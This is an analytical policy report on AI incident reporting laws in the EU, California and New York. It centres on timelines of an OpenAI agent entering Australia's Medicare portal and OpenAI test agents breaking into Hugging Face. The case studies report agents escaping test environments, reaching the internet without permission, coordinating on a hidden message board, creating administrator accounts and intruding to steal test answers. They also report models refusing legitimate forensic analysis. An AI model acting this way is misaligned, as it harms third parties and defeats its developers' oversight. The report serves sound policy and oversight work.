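# How governments can learn of AI incidents without waiting for the developer's report

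## Why governments usually hear from the developer first

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling a public authority that an AI system has caused harm, or has behaved in a way that makes serious harm more likely. The practice is new enough that in 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental body that sets economic standards, still described "AI incident" as an "emerging term" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The European Union, California and New York have now each passed laws that require incident reports, mainly from the company that built the system.

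Hearing from the developer first is a reasonable default, since the developer holds the records and can usually switch the system off. But it makes what officials know depend on what one company has noticed. Before the developer can report anything, somebody there has to see that something went wrong, trace it to the company's own system and decide that it meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. The developer's judgement that a reportable incident has happened is called its determination. The notice it then sends to a government is a self-report, and the time the law allows for sending it is the reporting clock.

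### The European clocks

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report incidents. The better known one, Article 73, has almost no practical effect yet. It requires providers (the Act's word for developers) of high-risk AI systems to report any "serious incident". High-risk systems are those for listed sensitive uses, such as employment and law enforcement, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. The definition of a serious incident that Sidhu and colleagues quote covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must already have happened, so Article 73 does not require a report when a system nearly shuts down a power grid.

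The European Commission's *Article 73* page says a provider must report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is also subject to a deadline, counted from the day the provider (or in some cases the deployer, the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 15 days in general, 10 days after a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people in several member states. A provider that needs more time may send an incomplete report first. Under the Commission's draft guidance, an indirect causal link is enough, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*.

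Hardly any of this binds anyone in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, moved the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set the requirements for them. It does not change the start date of the reporting duty in Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, so that duty has formally applied since August 2026. But the duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. The sensible reading is that nobody has to meet the 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines until December 2027.

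The other European duty is in force and covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models of the kind behind chatbots and agents (AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites). Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

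Article 55 gives no number of days, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose models does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A developer that signs it has 2 days to report after learning that its model has caused, or is reasonably suspected of having caused, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The law firm BCLP gives the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach as 5 days in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The longest limit is 15 days. After the first report, the developer must send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

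The European Commission says that the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both apply to agents. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an agent is not high-risk just because it is an agent. For an agent that writes software or browses the web, the Article 55 duty is probably the only one that matters, and that may still be true after 2027.

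### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy, lists four kinds:

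1. death or bodily injury that follows from "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (the learned numbers that make up a frontier model);
2. "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. death or bodily injury caused by "loss of control of a frontier model";
4. a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place, provided that this happens outside a test built to provoke such conduct, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

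Under the statute, theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury. "Catastrophic risk" is narrower still. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

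Only the fourth category covers conduct that hasn't yet hurt anyone, and it requires the developer to judge how much the incident raised the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's servers and copied data, injuring no one and doing a few million dollars of damage, would probably fall outside all four categories, unless it had also deceived its own developer badly enough to meet the fourth category's test. The claim that the state laws did not cover the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is based on a gap of this sort.

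A developer has 15 days to report after "discovering" a critical safety incident. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be a police force rather than the Office of Emergency Services.

New York adopted California's definition and shortened the main reporting deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its final amended form, gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours run from a "determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from the moment the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. The "reasonable belief" trigger is useful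 because it prevents a company from delaying the deadline by never reaching a conclusion.

The final amendments to New York's RAISE Act became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex bill history, 2026), and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). As of December 2026, the Act's 72-hour deadline is therefore not yet in force. Of the three jurisdictions, only California already has a statute that holds frontier developers to a fixed reporting deadline.

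The penalties are modest. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's cap is $1 million per violation. New York's fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a developer just above that threshold, the largest fine for a first failure to report is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

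### What happens before a clock starts

Every reporting trigger in these laws is something a company knows or believes. Suppose that on 1 March an agent slips out of its developer's control and disrupts a hospital's systems, and a patient is injured. On 20 March an engineer at the developer notices something odd in the logs. On 27 March the team traces it to the company's own model. On 3 April the lawyers conclude that the incident counts as a loss of control causing bodily injury.

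SB 53 does not define "discovering". A cautious company would count its 15 days from 20 March and report by 4 April, 34 days after the event. A less cautious one would count from 3 April and report by 18 April, 48 days after the event, and could argue that it had met the deadline. Under New York's law, the facts known on 27 March would probably support a reasonable belief, so the report would be due on 30 March. That is an improvement, but the state could still wait 29 days for the report, 26 of them before the reporting period began.

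How long the first step takes depends on the developer's monitoring, and the evidence on monitoring is not very reassuring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. These were faults in running services, not specifically safety incidents, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a developer would miss an agent misbehaving. But the paper's explanation for such gaps applies to safety incidents too. The signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the businesses that build on a model, and no single company sees them all. Some harms are so diffuse that the developer cannot detect them and depends on the people affected to report them.

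Attribution, or establishing which system and company caused an event, adds further delay. The hospital in the example may see an intruder without knowing that it is an AI agent, let alone whose. The developer may not know that an agent it saw behaving strangely had reached a hospital. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the firm that makes a model, the firm that builds a product on it and the firm that uses the product. They also argue that duties that rely on providers to disclose information do not address responsibility divided among these firms.

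The company's interests affect classification more directly than any other step. A report invites scrutiny, and the definitions are loose enough that a company can honestly conclude it has nothing to report. Lawmakers have tried to make reporting less risky for companies. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and the Commission has said that a report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. These measures probably help when a company is hesitating, but not when it has failed to notice an incident or has sincerely misclassified one.

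The Code of Practice requires its signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other third parties a clear way to report incidents to them. This could help developers notice incidents and considerably shorten the wait for their reports. It also means that outside warnings go to the developer, who decides whether the government needs to hear about them.

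### Three lags, and the one that deadlines limit

The total delay has three parts. Detection lag is the time from the event until someone who could report it notices it. Notification lag is the time from noticing until that person or organisation sends a notice. Receiver lag is the time from when the notice is sent until an official able to act learns of the event. In the hospital example, the detection lag is 19 days and the notification lag is 10 to 29 days, depending on the law and the lawyer.

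A reporting deadline limits the notification lag, and often only the last part of it. Under New York's "reasonable belief" standard and Article 73's "reasonable likelihood" standard, the deadline starts running somewhat earlier, while the company still only suspects an incident. No deadline in these laws limits the detection lag. Months can pass before any notice arrives, as happened when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 and the government heard of it in September.

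The laws also require little of the agencies that receive the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the statute sets no deadline, and the office "may" pass them on to the federal government or other state agencies. New York's new office will have similar discretion. The EU's Article 73 goes further, requiring a national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification and to notify the Commission immediately. Like the rest of the article, though, these requirements are on hold pending the high-risk definitions. The 24-hour rule in the two state laws may work better than any of these provisions because it has the developer report directly to an authority suited to the emergency.

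### Three tests for the alternatives

Shortening the reporting deadline can therefore bring only limited gains. Larger gains would have to come from other channels. A channel is a route by which a warning reaches a government from a given kind of source. A signal is one piece of information, received through a channel, that an incident may be under way or may have happened. Three tests can be used to compare channels.

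Speed is the time from the event until an official who can act knows of it, which is the sum of the three lags. A channel that detects an incident within minutes is still slow if its alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads until Monday.

Reliability covers four things: whether a channel misses incidents, whether it produces false alarms, whether it can settle attribution, and whether it is independent of the developer. Independence matters because a source that relies on the developer's records or goodwill is likely to fail in the same cases as the developer's report.

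A channel is politically feasible if it could exist and last. That depends on existing law, who supports or opposes the channel, its cost, and whether participation is voluntary or mandatory.

Self-reports set the standard of comparison. They are strong on attribution and should produce few false alarms, because the company has checked before it writes. They are feasible, since legislatures have already enacted them. They are weak on speed for the reasons above, and they have no independence at all. Seven other channels could make up for some of this:

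- Victims, meaning the people and organisations that an agent has harmed or whose systems it has entered, may see the effects before the developer does and can go to the authorities themselves.
- Outside researchers can find traces of agent activity in records that anyone may read.
- Employees of a developer may know of an incident that their company has missed, misjudged or kept quiet, and SB 53 protects some of them if they report it.
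- Public reporting lines take warnings from anyone, and SB 53 requires California to run one.
- Cloud and compute providers, which rent out the chips and data centres on which developers train and run models, can spot unusual activity on their own machines.
- Officials and investigators stationed inside a company can look at its records and question its staff without waiting for a notice.
- Continuous monitoring agreements would send telemetry, the records that a system produces automatically about its own activity, to a government as a matter of routine, so that nobody at the company has to decide first that an incident has occurred.

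## An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent intruded into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The incident is unusually well documented, so we can measure how long the government waited for a self-report and where the time went. In November the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline that is in places exact to the minute.

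### What the agent reached

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI kept for internal use, without the usual safeguards of its public models. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a digest of the company's statements and the press coverage. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency where outside researchers have traced similar attempts. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia.

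OpenAI says the agent ran commands on the server, wrote files to it, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The company and the government both say it reached no individual's medical records. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor". That is probably right, but as of early October nobody outside OpenAI and the government could check it, because neither had released the agent's activity logs.

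It is unclear whether this was a hack. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived copies of the portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had opened it to guests. Bot Mutiny explains that the agent may therefore have followed the site's instructions, and that the files it "wrote" may have been chart images that the portal generates for every visitor who asks for a chart. The Record published this before OpenAI said that the agent had run commands and retrieved credentials, which is harder to explain as ordinary use of the portal.

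Medicare was one of several sites involved. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The post covers four agencies: Services Australia, the Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

### Ninety-two days

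The agent entered the portal at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the entry internally by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days later. The last column of the table gives each lag's share of the total delay.

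| Lag | From | To | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agent enters the portal, 19 June | OpenAI has documented the entry, 12 August | 54 | 58.7% |
| Notification | 12 August | OpenAI emails Services Australia, 10 September | 29 | 31.5% |
| Receiver | 10 September | Prime minister's office and national cyber officials know, 19 September | 9 | 9.8% |
| Total | | | 92 | 100% |

The public heard on 24 September, after 97 days.

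The documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the detection lag could be somewhat shorter than 54 days and the notification lag longer by the same amount. OpenAI dates the discovery to "mid-August", which is roughly consistent with the documents.

The accounts also disagree about the day of the entry. Anthony Albanese gives it as 18 June in the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The difference is probably due to time zones, since 4 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra was still 18 June in California. Bot Mutiny counts 84 days from the entry to the email, but it uses the American date for the entry and the Australian date for the email. The count is 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone.

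When the receiver lag ended depends on who counts as an official able to act. The agency's own security staff, who could fix the portal, saw the email after a day and a half. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber defence and signals intelligence agency, heard after five days, on 15 September. The table uses nine days because a national response needed the people who learned last. Using the directorate's date instead would shorten the total to 88 days and raise the detection share to 61%.

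By any count, most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI noticed the entry. The company found it through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", not through routine monitoring, and it began that review after the Hugging Face incident in July. If that incident had not happened, or if its victim had kept quiet, the 54 days could easily have been longer.

Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had detected the agent in its own portal before OpenAI's email arrived. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Ax Sharma, head of research at the firm Manifold Security, thought the main lesson of the case was how slowly both OpenAI and the agency detected the activity. Sharma argued that if one of the best-resourced AI labs can't see in real time that its own agent is probing someone else's system,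 organisations that deploy agents should assume that they can't either, unless they monitor what those agents do.

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI says it waited the 29 days because it wanted to complete its investigation first and then give the agencies a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The Australians waited a month for a full account, but the delay did not make it much more accurate. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, the company's public post said that the model had retrieved some. Unless the two texts mean different things by "credentials", the email was still a preliminary account. There is a case for waiting, since a half-finished notice can be wrong and a government that receives many wrong notices will stop reading them carefully.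 The EU's Article 73 handles this problem more sensibly, by letting a company send an incomplete report first.

Albanese objected that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and had then sent an email to "just the public mailbox". Marles called the delay "utterly unacceptable" and said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned the incident when they met earlier in September.

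OpenAI has mostly conceded the point. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, acknowledged that it should have alerted the government sooner and promised changes including immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it will address the 29-day period but not the 54-day one.

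### What a deadline would have changed

Suppose OpenAI had been legally required to notify the Australian government within a set time of the discovery on 12 August, that it used all of that time, and that the government then took the same nine days to pass the message up.

| Clock from discovery | Notice due | Days from entry to notice | Days until the prime minister's office knows | Delay removed |
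|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | Sent 10 September | 83 | 92 | – |
| 15 days | 27 August | 69 | 78 | 15% |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 57 | 66 | 28% |
| 24 hours | 13 August | 55 | 64 | 30% |

A deadline would have helped, because four weeks is a long time if an intruder is still inside a system. But even the 24-hour deadline would have left 70% of the delay, and shortening the deadline from 72 hours to 24 saves only two days.

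Earlier detection would have helped far more than a reporting deadline. If OpenAI had noticed the entry within a week and still waited 29 days, as it did, the prime minister's office would have known after 45 days, 19 days sooner than under the strictest deadline in the table.

The table also makes deadlines look more effective than they might be in practice, because it is based on an agreed start date. OpenAI could have argued that it "discovered" a reportable incident only once its investigation was well advanced. Under a 15-day rule, the 10 September email would have been on time for any start date from 26 August onwards.

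It also assumes that the incident was reportable. It probably wasn't under California's SB 53, since it injured nobody and no published account describes the agent deceiving OpenAI. Even if it had been, California would have had no duty to tell the Australian government.

OpenAI made a determination of this kind about the Institute of Health and Welfare. The company notified Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, and the New South Wales bureau on 18 September. It told the institute only on 24 September, the day the story became public. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's reason was that the activity did not meet its disclosure thresholds, because the access seemed consistent with what the public could see. That may well be a fair judgement, but the agent had also tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls, and an agency might want to know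 that. OpenAI does not state the thresholds in its post.

### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, at an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Services Australia's cybersecurity team found it 35 and a half hours later, at 2.12 on Friday afternoon, during its "daily sweep" of the inbox.

After the weekend, on Monday, the team began checking whether the flaw was real, and its chief information security officer gave other technology executives in the agency an "initial heads-up" about a "potential vulnerability". On Tuesday 15 September the team confirmed the flaw with the help of its penetration testers, specialists who probe systems for weaknesses, and the agency informed the Signals Directorate. Gallagher heard at the end of that week, and Albanese and his office heard that weekend.

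The email sat unread for a day and a half of the nine days, and the other seven and a half passed after somebody had read it. The staff seem to have handled it like any tip about a flaw, by first checking that the flaw existed. That is sensible when a stranger writes in, but poorly suited to a large AI company reporting that its own model has already been inside the server and offering a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, 12 days after the offer.

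At the press conference in New York, a journalist asked Albanese how long the government had taken to retrieve the email from the public mailbox. He began his answer with the events of 15 September.

The slow handling of the report did no damage in the Medicare case, because the agent had entered and left the portal in June. In a faster-moving incident, it would matter a great deal. If a developer noticed an intrusion on the day it happened and reported it 24 hours later to the same inbox, and the government handled the report the same way, the prime minister's office would learn of it on the tenth day. The government would account for nine of those ten days. A strict reporting deadline is largely wasted unless reports go to a desk whose staff monitor it and know whom to call.

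### The Australian response

On 24 September Albanese announced a taskforce, led by his department, to review whether existing processes could cope with AI-related cyber incidents. Its members came from the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and other bodies that had handled the incident or should have heard of it sooner. He also referred the matter to parliament's committee on AI and asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the federal police should look at. As of early October, no source had reported a finding that the access was unlawful.

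The government published the 18 recommendations from the taskforce's "rapid review" on 10 November and accepted them in full. It did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't see what the taskforce concluded about the nine days.

News reports differ on what the government has promised. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that Australia will create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. The recommendation itself is more cautious, and accepting it commits the government to very little. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), it says the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and "agentic cyber incidents" among other things. Another proposal is for options on a "failure to prevent"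 offence. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

A reporting duty would probably be part of the AI safety legislation that the government plans to introduce in 2027. The deadline for reports, the events that would trigger them and the body that would receive them are undecided. The recommendation's wording suggests a wider duty than California's because it covers "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct that goes against what a system's developers or users intended, even if nobody is injured. A law drafted along those lines could cover the Medicare intrusion. But if the deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, as in California, then in a repeat of this case the Australian government would still not learn of the intrusion for the first 54 days, unless someone other than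 the developer told it.

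## The Hugging Face intrusion, reported first by its victim

Three weeks after an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This time the victim noticed. Hugging Face cut off the agents, reported the break-in to law enforcement within five days and published a warning, all before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. When Hugging Face made the report, nobody could yet say whose agents they were.

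### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI was testing how well agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents' whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the answers.

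OpenAI had several earlier chances to see that agents were getting out of their test environments. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

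A second alert came on 5 July, after a shared server went down. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the message board's significance at the time.

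*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said that the company ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic because it is the company's own and concerns a case it has already studied.

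OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, and its staff traced it to the right test but misjudged how much it mattered. Nobody outside the company knew about it, so no outsider could correct them.

Another missed warning became public only in September. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that he told Reuters that catching this in May could have prevented the July intrusion. Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence linking the two episodes. His claim is plausible, though OpenAI's decision on 27 June suggests that noticing the agents in May might not have been enough.

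### From break-in to disclosure

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | Agents begin preparing the attack from a machine outside OpenAI |
| Saturday 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| Monday 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement |
| Friday 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to check whether its own data is affected |
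| Sunday 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| Monday 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect the attack to OpenAI |
| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

According to OpenAI's log, the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on the Saturday. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on the Monday, so the agents were inside for about 58 hours.

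It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on the Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests the Monday. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests the Saturday.

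Both accounts could be right. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the company's systems did not connect them or raise their priority as they should have, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The weekend probably made this worse, since about two thirds of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

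The date of the report to the authorities is also uncertain. Booth mentions local police. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing Reuters, adds that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch about the attack. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) tried to establish when the FBI had heard, but the FBI declined to comment. It is safe to conclude that some law enforcement agency knew by 16 July, but it is unknown when the news reached the rest of the federal government.

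The police could learn only a limited amount from Hugging Face. The company had worked out that an autonomous AI agent system was behind the attack, but it didn't know which model powered the agents. It thought they might be running on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as "an AI agent framework".

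That gap could have been dangerous, because an official who has to guess the source of an attack might well guess wrong. Schneier says the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

The two companies identified the source by combining their evidence. The alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face then. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face so it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. It also told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

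OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, was therefore rather misleading in saying that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). The team had discovered some anomalous activity, but it needed the victim's help to establish that OpenAI's models had broken into another company.

### What a victim can and cannot see

Victims are a natural source of warnings because they see the damage on their own systems and don't need the developer's permission to speak. They often want help from the police or have to explain an outage to customers. They can also report an intrusion without knowing who or what caused it. A hospital that finds an intruder in its patient records will call for help whether the intruder is a criminal gang or an AI model looking for test answers.

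The main weakness is attribution, since an AI agent can look like any other intruder. Hugging Face could tell the difference partly because it is an AI company. It used language models to sort its security alerts and then to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which it says took hours instead of days. The first models it tried, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the analysis because their safeguards treated the attack material as dangerous. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines. A small hospital or a town council would probably lack both the staff and the hardware to do that.

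Agents can also leave confusing evidence. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that the early probing at Hugging Face appeared as a series of weak signals, each too minor to escalate. The logs also contained agents' monologues and test code that resembled malicious software. A victim could easily report damage that never happened or give the police the wrong explanation for real damage.

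Many victims don't notice an intrusion. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI said that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident and that it would notify the owners itself. No published account shows that any of those services reported the activity first. There is also no sign that Hugging Face noticed the probing in May, or that Services Australia noticed the agent in the Medicare portal. The July intrusion was unusually large and Hugging Face was unusually well equipped, so the case is a poor guide to how often victims will report an incident before the developer does.

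Victims may also be unwilling to report incidents. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that the attacker belonged to a company it worked with. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A business that depends on a developer's models might prefer to settle the matter privately if it knew from the start that the developer was responsible.

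### Reporting duties that victims already have

Many organisations must report cyber incidents whatever the cause. The EU's NIS2 directive applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and cloud computing. Article 23 requires them to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. This can include near misses, which Article 73 of the AI Act does not cover.

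In the early warning, the organisation only has to say whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The authority that receives the warning should respond within 24 hours where possible. EU member states had to write these rules into national law by October 2024, and many were late.

The American counterpart, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), has moved more slowly since becoming law in 2022. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. But the duty starts only when CISA's implementing rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 to finish it, and moved its target to May 2026. A major rule normally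 takes effect at least 60 days after publication, so CIRCIA's reporting duty probably applied to nobody yet when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face may fall outside both laws, and its disclosure mentions only law enforcement. The case can still show how the deadlines compare. The table assumes that every law applied, that Hugging Face became aware of the incident on 13 July and OpenAI on 20 July, and that each company took all the time allowed.

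| Deadline | Who reports | Latest date | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning, 24 hours | Victim | 14 July | 3 |
| CIRCIA, 72 hours | Victim | 16 July | 5 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 72 hours | Developer | 23 July | 12 |
| EU Code of Practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Developer | 25 July | 14 |
| California's SB 53, 15 days | Developer | 4 August | 24 |

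The NIS2 warning would arrive nine days before the RAISE report. Seven of those days come from the victim noticing sooner, and only two from the shorter deadline. Under cyber-incident laws, the victim also doesn't have to make the hardest judgements in the AI laws, such as whether a model escaped control or how much the risk of a catastrophe has risen.

The authority, however, receives a report of a cyber incident, and the NIS2 early warning has no question about whether an AI agent might be involved. A national cyber agency could collect a dozen reports of agents breaking into companies and file them all as ordinary crime, and the officials responsible for AI would not hear about them. Adding a question to the form would take little effort, although most victims would have to answer "don't know".

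### Did state law require OpenAI to report?

Many people treated OpenAI's announcement on 21 July as voluntary. Mackenzie Arnold, director of US policy at LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and law, told Booth that lawmakers had set the reporting threshold so high that companies would report "only the most grievous incidents". Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure. He said the final version, which followed lobbying by OpenAI and others, "allows companies to hide events like this".

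Booth's article describes both laws as covering only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53, the only one of the two in force in July, is worded a little more broadly. Nobody died or was injured, so its provisions on model weights and loss of control don't apply, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. The damage was also far from catastrophic, so the only remaining provision is the one on models that deceive their developer.

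A lawyer could make a case under that provision. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, though it is debatable whether creating them was deception or just trespass. The provision exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability. (The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July, has a broader exemption for "structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.) The conduct must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", which supports that argument but doesn't prove it.

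At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Arnold is therefore right in practice. The statute leaves some room for a different reading, but a company that chose not to report would have had a respectable defence, and the agency would have agreed with it.

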